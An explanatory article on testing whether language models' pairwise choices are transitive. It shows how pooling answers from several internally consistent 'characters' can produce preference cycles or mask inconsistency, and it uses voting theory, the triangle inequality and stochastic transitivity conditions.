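# How pooling consistent characters can make a language model's choices look intransitive, or falsely consistent

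## What does it mean to say that a language model's choices are transitive?

A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Economists and psychologists have long tested whether people are consistent in this way, and researchers now run the same kind of test on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They offer a model two options at a time, record its pick from each pair, and check whether the picks fit a single ranking.

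A language model's choices are sometimes intransitive. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven openly available models dilemmas about a runaway car, asking which of two people the car should sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but it picked the old woman over the athlete by a wide margin. These choices form a cycle, so no ranking of the three people can produce all of them.

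Each of the three verdicts about whom to sacrifice sums up many separate answers, which the researchers collected under several wordings and with the two people presented in both orders. No single conversation need have contained all three verdicts. The circle they form could mean that the model has no settled view, but it could also come from pooling the answers of several sources, each with its own consistent ranking. The totals can also form a consistent ranking when the individual answers fit no ranking at all. Whether the model's choices are transitive therefore depends on which choices are meant.

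### From a forced choice to a choice probability

Studies usually test a model's preferences with forced choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) drew pairs from a list of 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", asked 23 models which state they would prefer, and told them to reply with only "A" or "B". Chawla and colleagues report that models often refuse to choose, especially in hard ethical cases, or say that they are picking at random, and they discarded any reply that named neither option. A recorded choice can therefore reflect either a firm preference or a toss-up that the format forced into an answer.

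A model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the basic quantity is the choice probability p(AB), the probability that the model picks A when the alternative is B. When A and B are the only permitted answers, p(BA) = 1 − p(AB).

Researchers get this number in one of two ways. The first is to calculate it from the model's token probabilities. At each step a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a number), and a sampling procedure then draws one. If the prompt calls for a one-token answer, a researcher can read the probabilities before the draw. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, did this with five models, labelling two moral violations "1" and "2" and asking which was worse. Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.54 and "2" a probability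 of 0.36, with the rest spread over other tokens. The choice probability for the first violation is then 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6. In their data, the two labels together had more than 98% of the probability on average in every model.

One reading is enough because the same prompt returns the same numbers every time. The method requires access to those numbers, which ruled out Anthropic's Claude. It also measures the model's choice before the model writes any reasoning. This limit matters because models that reason before they answer sometimes reach a different conclusion.

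The other way is to ask the model the same question many times and count its answers. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, asked ten Llama models from Meta to choose between gambles and had 20 answers for each pair in a given format. Such counts are subject to sampling error. If a model is evenly split between two options, the proportion choosing either one in 20 answers has a standard error of about 0.11. So when the true probability of choosing an option is 0.55, the other option will quite often get the majority.

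The counts also depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how closely the draw follows the computed probabilities. At temperature zero, the procedure always takes the most probable token. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, presents the same pair of films ten times at temperature zero and requires at least 95% agreement. Passing this check shows that the set-up is repeatable, but it cannot distinguish a probability of 0.51 from one of 0.99, because at temperature zero both should give the same answer every time.

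Either way, the researcher normally asks each question in a fresh conversation. Earlier text in a conversation is part of the model's input, so an answer to one question can change the answer to the next. Song and colleagues ran every trial separately for this reason. But a fresh conversation also removes whatever in the earlier text kept the answers consistent. *PICon* (2026), a test of chatbots set up to play a particular person, repeated the same basic questions after wiping the conversation. Average consistency scores ranged from 0.31 for one group of these chatbots to 0.92 for another.

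### Why anyone cares whether preferences are transitive

If a chooser has a preference between every two options in a finite set (a property called completeness) and those preferences are transitive, a utility function can represent them. It assigns each option a number so that U(A) > U(B) exactly when the chooser prefers A to B. One such function scores each option by the number of options the chooser ranks below it. If the chooser prefers A to B, then by transitivity A ranks above B and everything below B, so A's score is higher. No utility function can represent a cycle in which the chooser prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A) would make a number larger than itself. Allowing ties complicates the wording but doesn't change the result.

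The scores only rank the options. Any rescaling that keeps the order fits the choices equally well, so the scores don't measure how much better A is than B.

This is why transitivity became a test of whether a model has values. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent when they are complete and transitive, and they took the coherence they measured as evidence that value systems emerge in language models. Wasson and colleagues use transitivity more cautiously, as a necessary condition. They argue that a model cannot have made its moral choices by ranking moral wrongs if no ranking fits those choices, but that choices that fit a ranking may still come from a process with no moral content.

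The money pump is an older, practical argument against cyclic preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who holds C, will pay a little to swap it for B, a little more to swap B for A, and a little more to swap A for C. They then hold C again but have less money. The argument applies only to a single chooser who holds all three preferences throughout the trading. A cycle in choices totalled over thousands of separate conversations does not show that such a chooser exists.

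### Three things that can be transitive or not

The first candidate is the set of answers a model gives in one conversation. If it is asked to choose between A and B, B and C, and A and C, its answers can form eight patterns. Six match the six possible rankings of the options, and the other two are cycles. This is the closest analogue to asking one person at one moment, but the model's earlier answers are in its context when it gives the later ones, and the answers may agree for that reason alone. The studies described above mostly measure something else, because they put each question in a separate conversation.

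Three answers from three separate conversations don't show whether the model's underlying choice probabilities are transitive. Suppose the model chooses A over B, B over C, and A over C with probability 0.6 each, and the answers are independent. The chance that one answer from each pair makes a cycle is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 for one direction plus 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 for the other, or 24%. Choosing by coin toss would give 25%. If the probabilities are all 0.9, the chance is still 9%. So single answers can easily form a cycle even when the model tends to follow the same ranking in every pair.

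The second candidate is the majority relation formed by those leanings, which puts A above B whenever the model picks A more than half the time. In the example just given, it produces a consistent ranking of A over B over C. The cycle of the athlete, the executive and the old woman is a cycle in the majority relation. Mazeika and colleagues, who report that cycles become rare as models grow, also work from preferences that already combine many answers. The majority relation discards the size of each majority, so 51% counts for as much as 99%.

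The third is the choice probabilities themselves, and the axiom does not apply to them as it stands. Song and colleagues point out that transitivity is a statement about definite preferences and contains no random variables, whereas a probability of 0.6 is not a definite preference. If p(AB) = p(BC) = 0.95 and p(AC) = 0.51, the majority relation is transitive, but it seems odd for a chooser to be nearly certain about A over B and B over C, yet almost undecided between A and C. Whether this counts as a violation depends on how the axiom is translated into inequalities between probabilities. Several translations are in use, and they can give different answers for the same three probabilities.

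### What researchers pool

Pooling means averaging or adding up answers before testing them. Most studies do some of it, usually for good reasons. Repeated answers reduce sampling error. Language models also tend to favour an option because of its position in the prompt, so researchers present each pair in both orders and combine the results. But this can also mislead, because a model that always picks whatever comes first chooses a given option with probability 1 in one order and 0 in the other. Pooling turns this into 0.5, the same figure that real indifference would give.

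Answers can also be pooled across wordings of the prompt. Chawla and colleagues used four wordings for each task, and in the joke-rating task two of the four told the model that it was a comedian with professional experience. Pooling across those wordings mixes answers given in a role with answers given outside one. A second analysis separated wordings and orders to check for such effects.

Pooling over items goes further than other kinds of pooling because it combines answers to different questions. To compare seven moral principles, including loyalty and physical care, Wasson and colleagues represented each principle by six one-sentence stories of varying severity. The choice between a breach of loyalty and a breach of care thus appeared as six pairs of stories, each in two orders. Averaging those twelve probabilities into a single number for "care against loyalty" assumes that they all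 measure the same thing.

| Study | What the models compared | Pooled for the test | Kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Gambles, in sets of five | Ten random seeds, both orders | Six ways of displaying the gambles |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 500 states of the world | Repeated answers, framings, both orders | Models |
| Chawla and colleagues | 50 items in each of four tasks | Repeated answers, four wordings, both orders | Wordings and orders, in a second analysis |
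| Wasson and colleagues | Seven moral principles | Six sets of stories and both orders, in a second analysis | Each set of stories in each order |

### Why one might speak of several characters

Here, a character is a hypothetical source of answers with its own ranking of the options. The idea comes from how developers train language models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a huge amount of text written by people who disagree with one another. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, partly with feedback from human raters who may also hold different values. Chawla and colleagues suggest that both stages leave the model with a population of perspectives, which they call a "parliament of thoughts".

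*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a pre-trained model as a mixture over speakers, in which the model draws a speaker from those who might plausibly have written the text so far, then draws what that speaker would write next. A short description leaves many speakers possible, so two runs from the same description can contradict each other. Kang and colleagues hold that this is not an error in the model, because the two runs have drawn different speakers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as something that may behave differently in different situations but must have consistent values. Having consistent values is close to having a ranking of one's own.

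Most preference tests, however, use post-trained models, and it is less clear whether these can be described as mixtures of characters. Kang and colleagues themselves say that post-training aims at one uniform voice and that the resulting models no longer have a simple description as mixtures. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) see more continuity with pretraining. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they propose that post-training picks out and refines one of the characters the model has already learned to simulate, the helpful Assistant. Even so, they think training leaves a distribution over versions of the Assistant rather than one persona that is coherent across all contexts, and that both chance and the wording of the conversation affect which version appears.

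Experiments give this some support, but the evidence is weaker for a bare forced choice. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped 275 roles in the internal activity of three models and found that post-training ties a model only loosely to its default persona. Emotional conversations, and ones that pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, pulled it away from that persona, while bounded, practical requests kept it in place. A one-line question with two permitted answers looks much more like the practical requests.

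*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant here because it measures preferences by pairwise choice. The researchers had a model choose between tasks, first with no role and then under prompts that assigned it one. The preference scores of an "evil" persona correlated slightly negatively with those of the default Assistant (r = −0.146), so one set of weights can produce rankings that disagree. But the researchers prompted the model to adopt the evil persona, so the result doesn't show that a model with no assigned role moves between rankings from one conversation to the next.

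A "character" is an as-if description that summarises behaviour. Chawla and colleagues describe their own orderings in the same way. The choices look as if several rankings had generated them, but no claim about mechanism follows. With one-token answers, it is hard to see how the choices alone could support more. The model computes a probability for "A" and one for "B", and one answer is sampled, with no visible earlier step in which a character is chosen. A probability of 0.6 for "A" could arise because six characters in ten would always pick A, or because one undecided character leans slightly towards it. Any evidence for several characters in such data therefore has to come from how the probabilities for different pairs relate to one another.

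## How can characters that are each consistent produce a cycle together?

Suppose a model answers each question as one of three characters, each equally likely. The first ranks the options A, B, C from best to worst, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Each character always answers according to its ranking. A researcher asks about each pair many times, starting a new conversation each time, so the character is drawn again for every answer.

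| Character's ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Pooled winner | A (2/3) | B (2/3) | C (2/3) |

The pooled choices put A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 2/3. This is a cycle, although no single character's preferences are cyclic. A different pair of characters forms each majority, so each character is outvoted once.

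If one character answered all three questions in a single conversation, its answers would always fit a ranking. But if the researcher takes one answer per pair from three separate conversations, the chance of a cycle is (2/3)³ = 8/27 for the direction above plus (1/3)³ = 1/27 for the reverse, or one in three. Answers chosen by coin toss would form a cycle one time in four, so by this measure three perfectly consistent characters look less consistent than random answers.

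### How much the weights matter

The cycle doesn't need equal weights. Only the BCA character puts B above A, so p(AB) is 1 minus that character's weight. Similarly, p(BC) is 1 minus the weight of CAB, and p(CA) is 1 minus the weight of ABC. All three probabilities exceed 1/2 exactly when every weight is below 1/2. With weights of 0.45 for ABC, 0.35 for BCA and 0.20 for CAB, A beats B with probability 0.65, B beats C with 0.80 and C beats A with 0.55. If one character's weight rises above 1/2, the majority relation matches that character's ranking.

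With these three rankings, the probabilities around the cycle always add up to 2. No mixture of consistent rankings can exceed that total, because each ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps. The triangle inequality is another form of this limit. The weakest majority in a three-way cycle is therefore at most 2/3.

A model might also contain characters with the other three rankings, ACB, BAC and CBA. *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions* (Elsholtz and List, 2005) gives an exact condition for a cycle in this general case. A ranking and its reverse disagree about every pair of options, so equal amounts of the two cancel out. Cancelling ABC against CBA, BCA against ACB, and CAB against BAC leaves a surplus of at most one ranking from each. A cycle exists if and only if the surpluses belong to ABC, BCA and CAB, or to their three reverses, and each surplus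 is less than half of the three combined. So every three-way majority cycle is the case in the table, possibly with unequal weights, plus some rankings that cancel.

### From church elections to a single person

Chawla and colleagues, who apply this problem to language models, trace it to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. The Marquis de Condorcet analysed it in 1785, and it is now known as Condorcet's paradox. Both men wrote about groups, and few theorists call a committee irrational because its majorities form a cycle.

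The mathematician Kenneth May applied the idea to individuals. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954), he argued that we should expect people who judge options by several criteria to have cyclic preferences sometimes, and that no utility function could then describe them. He asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. From best to worst, the partners ranked ABC for intelligence, BCA for looks and CAB for wealth, so the three criteria took the place of Condorcet's three voters.

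*How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) reports that 17 of May's 62 students chose cyclically. All 17 chose A over B, B over C and C over A, as they would if they counted the criteria on which each partner came out ahead. If their cycles had been careless slips, equally likely to run in either direction, the chance of all 17 agreeing would have been 1 in 65,536. The experiment shows that some people choose this way, but the choices were hypothetical, and the other 45 students gave consistent rankings, 21 of them simply from most to least intelligent.

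May's mechanism differs from a mixture because it applies all the criteria to every choice, so a student who kept to the rule would give the same three cyclic answers each time. In a mixture, only one character produces each answer, and the cycle exists only in the totals.

### Any pattern of wins is possible

With more than three options, many more patterns of wins and losses are possible, and consistent voters can produce all of them. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that for any choice of winner in each pair, some collection of consistent rankings has exactly those majorities.

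The proof constructs the pool by adding two characters for each pair of options. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) works through the construction for four options. To make A beat B, it adds one character that ranks the options ABCD and one that ranks them DCAB. Both put A above B, but they disagree on the other five pairs, so their votes on those pairs cancel. Doing this for all six pairs takes 12 characters, and the intended winner of each pair gets 7 of the 12 votes. With three options and a cycle as the target, the construction gives Condorcet's three rankings, each used twice.

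McGarvey's theorem guarantees the direction of each majority but puts little constraint on its size. For n options, the recipe uses n(n − 1) characters, and the winner of each pair gets a share of 1/2 + 1/(n(n − 1)). With 50 options, the number in each of Chawla and colleagues' tasks, the recipe needs 2,450 characters and produces majorities of 50.04%.

Later mathematicians cut the number of characters needed for n options to the order of n/log n, as *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) reports. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) extends the exact results for small committees. Three voters can produce every pattern on up to seven options, but not every pattern on eight. Five voters can produce every pattern on up to 12 options, and the smallest pattern they cannot produce has between 13 and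 22. These results assume that each voter counts equally. The three-voter result also covers three characters with unequal weights, provided each weight is below 1/2, because any two then outweigh the third.

With enough consistent characters, any majority relation is possible, meaning any pattern of which option wins each pair. So the majority relation alone can never refute the idea that consistent characters produced it. Testing that idea also requires the sizes of the majorities.

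When there are no ties, every longer majority cycle contains a three-way cycle, so longer cycles add no new kind of majority inconsistency. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Elsholtz and List repeat this step to reduce a longer cycle of any length to a three-way one.

A longer cycle can have much larger majorities, though. Bar-Hillel and Margalit consider a rule that picks one option over another if it ranks higher on at least 11 of 12 dimensions. Even under this rule, 12 options can form a cycle. If the options are arranged in a circle and each of 12 characters ranks them clockwise from a different starting point, every option beats its clockwise neighbour 11 to 1. Taking every fourth option leaves a three-way cycle with majorities of 8 to 4, or two-thirds.

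### Two characters

Two noise-free characters cannot produce a cycle. If one has a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4, a choice they agree on has probability 1, and when they disagree, the heavier character's choice has probability 0.6. The majority relation is therefore the heavier character's ranking. With equal weights, every disagreement is an exact tie, so only unanimous choices count as majorities. Bachmeier and colleagues show that the resulting relation is always transitive.

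Exact ties can still mislead a researcher who works from counts of answers. If two equally weighted characters rank three options in opposite orders, every choice probability is 0.5. The observed majority for each pair then depends only on sampling error, and with an odd number of answers per pair, the three majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time.

Two characters can produce a real cycle if their preferences are graded, meaning that each usually picks the option it ranks higher but sometimes picks the other. The Bradley–Terry model describes such preferences. Each option has a score, and the probability of choosing X over Y is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the score of X minus the score of Y. The probability is 0.5 when d is zero and approaches 1 as d increases. The mixtures that Chawla and colleagues fit to real models have graded characters of this kind and also allow for purely random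 answers.

Suppose character 1 has a weight of 0.6 and mildly prefers C to B and B to A, with a score gap of 0.8 at each step. Suppose character 2 has a weight of 0.4 and strongly prefers A to B and B to C, with a gap of 1.6 at each step. The gaps add up, so the gap between A and C is 1.6 for character 1 and 3.2 for character 2.

| Choice | Character 1 (weight 0.6) | Character 2 (weight 0.4) | Pooled |
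|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.310 | 0.832 | 0.519 |
| B over C | 0.310 | 0.832 | 0.519 |
| C over A | 0.832 | 0.039 | 0.515 |

The first pooled figure is 0.6 × 0.310 + 0.4 × 0.832 = 0.519, and the last is 0.6 × 0.832 + 0.4 × 0.039 = 0.515. All three pooled figures are above 1/2, so the pooled choices form a cycle even though each character has one fixed set of scores.

The cycle arises because character 1 has more weight but milder preferences than character 2. Between A and B, character 1 leans away from an even split by 0.190, while character 2 leans the other way by 0.332. Multiplied by the characters' weights, these leans become 0.114 and 0.133, so character 2's preference wins. The same happens between B and C. Between A and C, both characters' score gaps double, but character 2 was already fairly sure of its choice and has less room to become surer. Its lean grows from 0.332 to 0.461,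 while character 1's grows from 0.190 to 0.332. The weighted leans are now 0.199 for character 1 and 0.184 for character 2, so character 1's preference wins.

With these scores, the cycle survives only while character 1's weight is between about 0.58 and 0.64. Below that range the pooled majorities match character 2's ranking on every pair, and above it they match character 1's. The majorities are also small enough that a researcher relying on repeated answers would need roughly 4,500 per pair before 0.515 was two standard errors above 0.5, though token probabilities could show it directly. Only one of the characters has to be graded. If character 2 always chose according to its ranking and character 1 had steps of 1.0, the cycle would remain, with pooled figures of 0.561, 0.561 and 0.528.

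This doesn't contradict the result for two noise-free characters, because a graded character is itself equivalent to a mixture of rankings. Draw its first choice from the three options with probabilities proportional to e^score, then draw its second choice from the remaining two in the same way. The rankings this procedure generates have exactly the Bradley–Terry choice probabilities. The two graded characters thus spread their weight over all six rankings:

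| Ranking | Pooled weight | Reverse ranking | Pooled weight | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.291 | CBA | 0.253 | 0.038 |
| BCA | 0.138 | ACB | 0.105 | 0.034 |
| CAB | 0.124 | BAC | 0.090 | 0.034 |

The cancelling that Elsholtz and List describe leaves Condorcet's three rankings with nearly equal weights. A researcher who asks each question in a separate conversation could not tell these two graded characters from six noise-free ones, because both sets give the same probability for every pair.

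### When cycles should be rare

Disagreement between characters often produces no cycle. Suppose the options are safe (A), moderate (B) and risky (C) investments, and the characters differ only in how much risk they like. Each has a favourite level of risk and likes an option less the further it is from that level in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black proved in the 1940s that when all voters have single-peaked preferences, majority preferences are transitive, apart from complications with ties.

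Amartya Sen generalised the result in 1966 with a condition called value restriction. In every set of three options, there must be one that no voter ranks first, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last. Single-peaked preferences meet this condition because no one ranks the middle option last. For example, a character who likes risk may rank the investments CBA and a cautious one ABC, but neither ranks B, the moderate investment, last.

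Elsholtz and List give a short proof. If A beats B and B beats C, adding the two majorities shows that ABC has more weight than its reverse, CBA. Adding the other two pairs of majorities in the same way shows that BCA outweighs ACB and CAB outweighs BAC. A cycle in this direction therefore needs weight on all three of ABC, BCA and CAB, which together put every option in every position. If some option never appears in some position, at least one of these rankings is missing and the cycle cannot form. The same argument rules out a cycle in the opposite direction.

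This protection depends on each character always following its own ranking. The two graded characters in the example above disagree along a single line, one ranking the options ABC and the other CBA, but they still produce a cycle. They occasionally choose against their own rankings, which introduces the rankings that value restriction would exclude. The cycle is weak and occurs only when the weights are finely balanced.

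The protection also fails when options differ in several ways at once. The people in Chawla and colleagues' runaway-car dilemmas differ in age, sex and occupation, and one character might care most about age while another cares most about occupation. There may then be no single line that fits all the rankings, so cycles should be more common in such dilemmas than in choices where the only issue is how much risk to take.

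### How often majorities form a cycle

A common benchmark assumes that each voter's ranking is random, with all six rankings of three options equally likely. As the number of voters grows, the probability of a cycle approaches 8.77%. If the three pairwise majorities were independent, it would be 25%, the chance that three coin tosses all match. But each voter's consistency makes the majorities depend on one another. Four of the six rankings satisfy exactly one of "A over B" and "B over C", one satisfies both, and one satisfies neither. The two margins of victory therefore have a correlation of −1/3, as do the other pairs of margins around the cycle. For a large electorate, the margins follow a normal distribution, and the probability of a cycle, which occurs when all three margins have the same sign, is 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3), or about 0.0877.

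Equally likely rankings are close to a worst case for cycles. Tsetlin and colleagues proved that, for three candidates and very large samples, no other distribution of rankings makes cycles more likely, unless the population's majorities are already cyclic or have ties that make them intransitive. Another benchmark treats every division of the weight among the six rankings as equally likely, and gives a 6.25% probability of a cycle. This benchmark suits a model whose characters have unknown weights.

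Both figures are for a single set of three options, or triple. Fifty options contain 19,600 triples, so if all rankings were equally likely, about 1,700 triples would be cyclic on average. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that when at least three people rank the options at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as options are added. This holds even if some options tend to rank higher than others. One cycle in a long list is therefore weak evidence of anything, and the share of cyclic triples is more informative.

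Real electorates produce far fewer cycles than the random benchmark. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) searched several large collections of ranked ballots for a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head.

| Elections | Number | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian states and cities | 328 | 0 |
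| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 (26%) |

These counts are only a rough guide to cycles. A tie for first place can also leave an election without a Condorcet winner, especially when few people vote, and a cycle among the losing candidates doesn't show up in the counts.

The two American cases were both narrow cycles. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race with about 10,000 voters, Cam Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15, and Arab beat Gordon by 225. In a 2022 school board race in Oakland, the margins in the cycle were 299, 557 and 46 votes. Changing a few dozen ballots would have removed either cycle.

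The online polls were much smaller, and those with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options. Andrew Myers, the operator of the polling service, found in an earlier analysis that 17% of its polls with at least 10 votes had cycles, compared with only 1.2% of those with at least 300. Small groups are more often evenly split, and their results depend more on who happened to vote.

A language model with a few characters may be closer to one of these small polls than to a national electorate. Collecting more answers doesn't change that, because it only measures the characters' weights more precisely. If three characters hold Condorcet's rankings and each has less than half the weight, a researcher who collects a million answers will still find a cycle, and will be more confident that it is real.

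## Which choice patterns can a mixture of consistent rankings produce?

A mixture of consistent characters can produce any pattern of pairwise winners, so we can rule out such a mixture only from the sizes of the majorities. In the earlier example with p(AB) = p(BC) = 0.95 and p(AC) = 0.51, the majorities form a ranking, but no mixture of consistent characters could produce those probabilities. If 95% of the weight is on characters that put A above B, and 95% is on characters that put B above C, then at least 90% is on characters that do both. Those characters also put A above C, so p(AC) must be at least 0.90.

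### The triangle inequality

The same reasoning gives a limit for any three options. Take one ranking and write 1 for each of the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "A is above C" that is true of it, and 0 for each that is false. Add the first two numbers and subtract the third. If the first two statements are both true, the third is true as well, and the result is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If at most one of them is true, the result cannot exceed 1 either. In a mixture, each choice probability is the weighted average of these 0s and 1s over the characters, and an average of numbers that never exceed 1 cannot exceed 1. So every mixture, whatever its characters and weights, satisfies

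p(AB) + p(BC) − p(AC) ≤ 1.

The triangle inequality can be rearranged as p(CA) ≤ p(CB) + p(BA). Its name comes from the matching rule for distances, that the direct route between two places is never longer than a detour through a third. The inequality holds here because a ranking that puts C above A must also put C above B or B above A.

Applying the inequality to the same options in reverse order gives a lower limit of 0 for p(AB) + p(BC) − p(AC). Together, the two limits mean that the probabilities around the circle, p(AB) + p(BC) + p(CA), must total between 1 and 2. Because the total can't exceed 2, the weakest majority in a three-way cycle is at most 2/3.

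Longer cycles allow larger majorities. *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox* (Usiskin, 1964) examines how large the smallest majority can be in a cycle of n candidates. A single ranking can agree with at most n − 1 of the n steps around a circle, because agreeing with all of them would put an option above itself. The probabilities of the n steps therefore add up to at most n − 1, so the smallest is at most (n − 1)/n. A mixture reaches this bound when it gives equal weight to the n rankings that run clockwise around the circle, one from each starting point. With three options the bound is two thirds, so no mixture of consistent characters can produce a cycle with 70% majorities. With 50 options, a mixture can produce a cycle with a 98% majority at every step.

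If every choice probability lies between 1/3 and 2/3, the triangle inequality holds whichever option wins each pair, because p(AB) + p(BC) − p(AC) is at most 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A model can therefore violate the inequality only if it chooses one option more than 2/3 of the time in at least one pair.

### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

Most research on choice probabilities has used a different family of conditions, which carry the transitivity axiom over to probabilities more directly. They all start from the premise that p(AB) and p(BC) are at least 1/2, and differ in what they then require of p(AC):

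- Weak stochastic transitivity requires p(AC) to be at least 1/2.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least as large as the smaller of p(AB) and p(BC).
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least as large as the larger of the two.

Each condition must hold for every set of three options, in every order. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon) uses a slightly stricter version of the moderate condition that excludes certain exact ties, but no finite set of answers could distinguish the two versions.

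The Bradley–Terry model is stricter still, because it fixes p(AC) exactly. The odds of choosing A over C must equal the odds of choosing A over B multiplied by the odds of choosing B over C. If p(AB) is 0.6 and p(BC) is 0.8, those odds are 1.5 to 1 and 4 to 1, so the odds of choosing A over C are 6 to 1, a probability of 0.857.

| Condition | p(AC) when p(AB) = 0.6 and p(BC) = 0.8 | p(AC) when both are 0.95 |
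|---|---|---|
| Mixture of rankings | At least 0.40 | At least 0.90 |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 0.50 | At least 0.50 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least 0.60 | At least 0.95 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 0.80 | At least 0.95 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.857 | 0.997 |

Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that the majority relation contain no cycle (apart from complications with ties). We would expect strong stochastic transitivity from a chooser that has a single score for each option and the same kind of noise in every comparison. The probability of choosing one option over another then depends only on the gap between their scores, and rises with that gap. If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. The chooser is therefore at least as likely to choose A over C as to choose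 A over B or B over C.

An example from the statistician L. J. Savage, retold by He and Natenzon, shows why people might reasonably violate strong stochastic transitivity. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell. The child would certainly choose the bicycle with the bell over the plain one, but still can't decide between it and the pony. Strong stochastic transitivity would require the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time.

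A pool of two consistent characters can violate the strong condition without producing a cycle. Call the bicycle with the bell A, the plain bicycle B and the pony C. One character, with a weight of 0.6, prefers bicycles and ranks the options ABC. The other, with a weight of 0.4, prefers ponies and ranks them CAB. Both prefer A to B, so p(AB) = 1, while p(BC) and p(AC) are both 0.6. The strong condition requires p(AC) to be 1, so the pool violates it by a wide margin. The majority relation is still ABC, so there is no cycle. Chawla and colleagues test language models against strong stochastic transitivity, so a violation in their sense need not be a cycle.

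A violation can also occur without a mixture of characters. In an experiment by Tversky and Russo (1969), which He and Natenzon describe, inmates of a Michigan prison had to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked it 85% of the time when the other rectangle had a similar shape and 67% of the time when the shapes differed. They split evenly between the two equal rectangles. Under the strong condition, the 67% should have been at least 85%. Differences in taste are an unlikely explanation, because the question had a correct answer and similar shapes are easier to compare.

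He and Natenzon prove that moderate stochastic transitivity captures exactly this kind of effect. Choice probabilities satisfy their version of it if and only if the probability of choosing one option over another is an increasing function of the utility gap between the two divided by a "distance" between them. This distance measures how different the options are, and thus how hard they are to compare. It must behave like an ordinary distance, so going from one option to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. If the distance is the same for every pair, the strong condition also holds.

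Moderate stochastic transitivity also implies every triangle inequality. If p(AC) is at least the smaller of p(AB) and p(BC), then p(AB) + p(BC) − p(AC) is at most the larger of p(AB) and p(BC), and so at most 1.

### Passing one test and failing the other

No such implication connects weak stochastic transitivity with the mixture model. In the first column of the table above, the mixture model is the more lenient of the two, and in the second it is the stricter. Wasson and colleagues give a pair of examples that settle the point. In the order p(AB), p(BC), p(AC), they are:

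- **1, 1, 0.5.** No majority points the wrong way, so weak stochastic transitivity holds. But every character must rank A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C, which would make p(AC) equal to 1. The triangle inequality fails, with a total of 1.5.
- **0.6, 0.6, 0.4.** The majorities form a cycle, so weak stochastic transitivity fails. The triangle inequality holds, with a total of 0.8, and some mixture does produce these numbers. One that works puts 80% of the weight on Condorcet's three rankings, in equal shares, and 20% on their reverses.

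A researcher who reports that a model's choices "satisfy transitivity" could therefore mean that the choices contain no majority cycle, or that a mixture of consistent characters could have produced them. A model can have one property without the other. The first set of numbers contains no majority cycle, yet no mixture of consistent characters could have produced it, while the second contains a cycle and could easily have come from such a mixture.

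### The linear ordering polytope

With three options there are three choice probabilities, one for each pair, and together they give a point in a cube with sides of length 1. Each of the cube's eight corners represents a way of choosing with certainty in every pair. Six corners are rankings and two are cycles. A mixture is a weighted average of the six ranking corners, so the points that mixtures can reach form a solid with those six corners. This solid is the cube with a pyramid cut off at each of the two cyclic corners, and the triangle inequalities describe the cuts. Each pyramid takes up a sixth of the cube, so mixtures can reach two-thirds of it.

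Weak stochastic transitivity instead removes a cube with sides of length 1/2 from each of the same two corners. Each cube is an eighth of the whole volume, so three-quarters remains.

With more options, the picture needs one dimension for each pair. Five options have 10 pairs and 120 possible rankings, so the solid has 10 dimensions and 120 corners. Mathematicians call it the linear ordering polytope. A polytope is a shape with flat faces in any number of dimensions, and a linear order is a ranking without ties.

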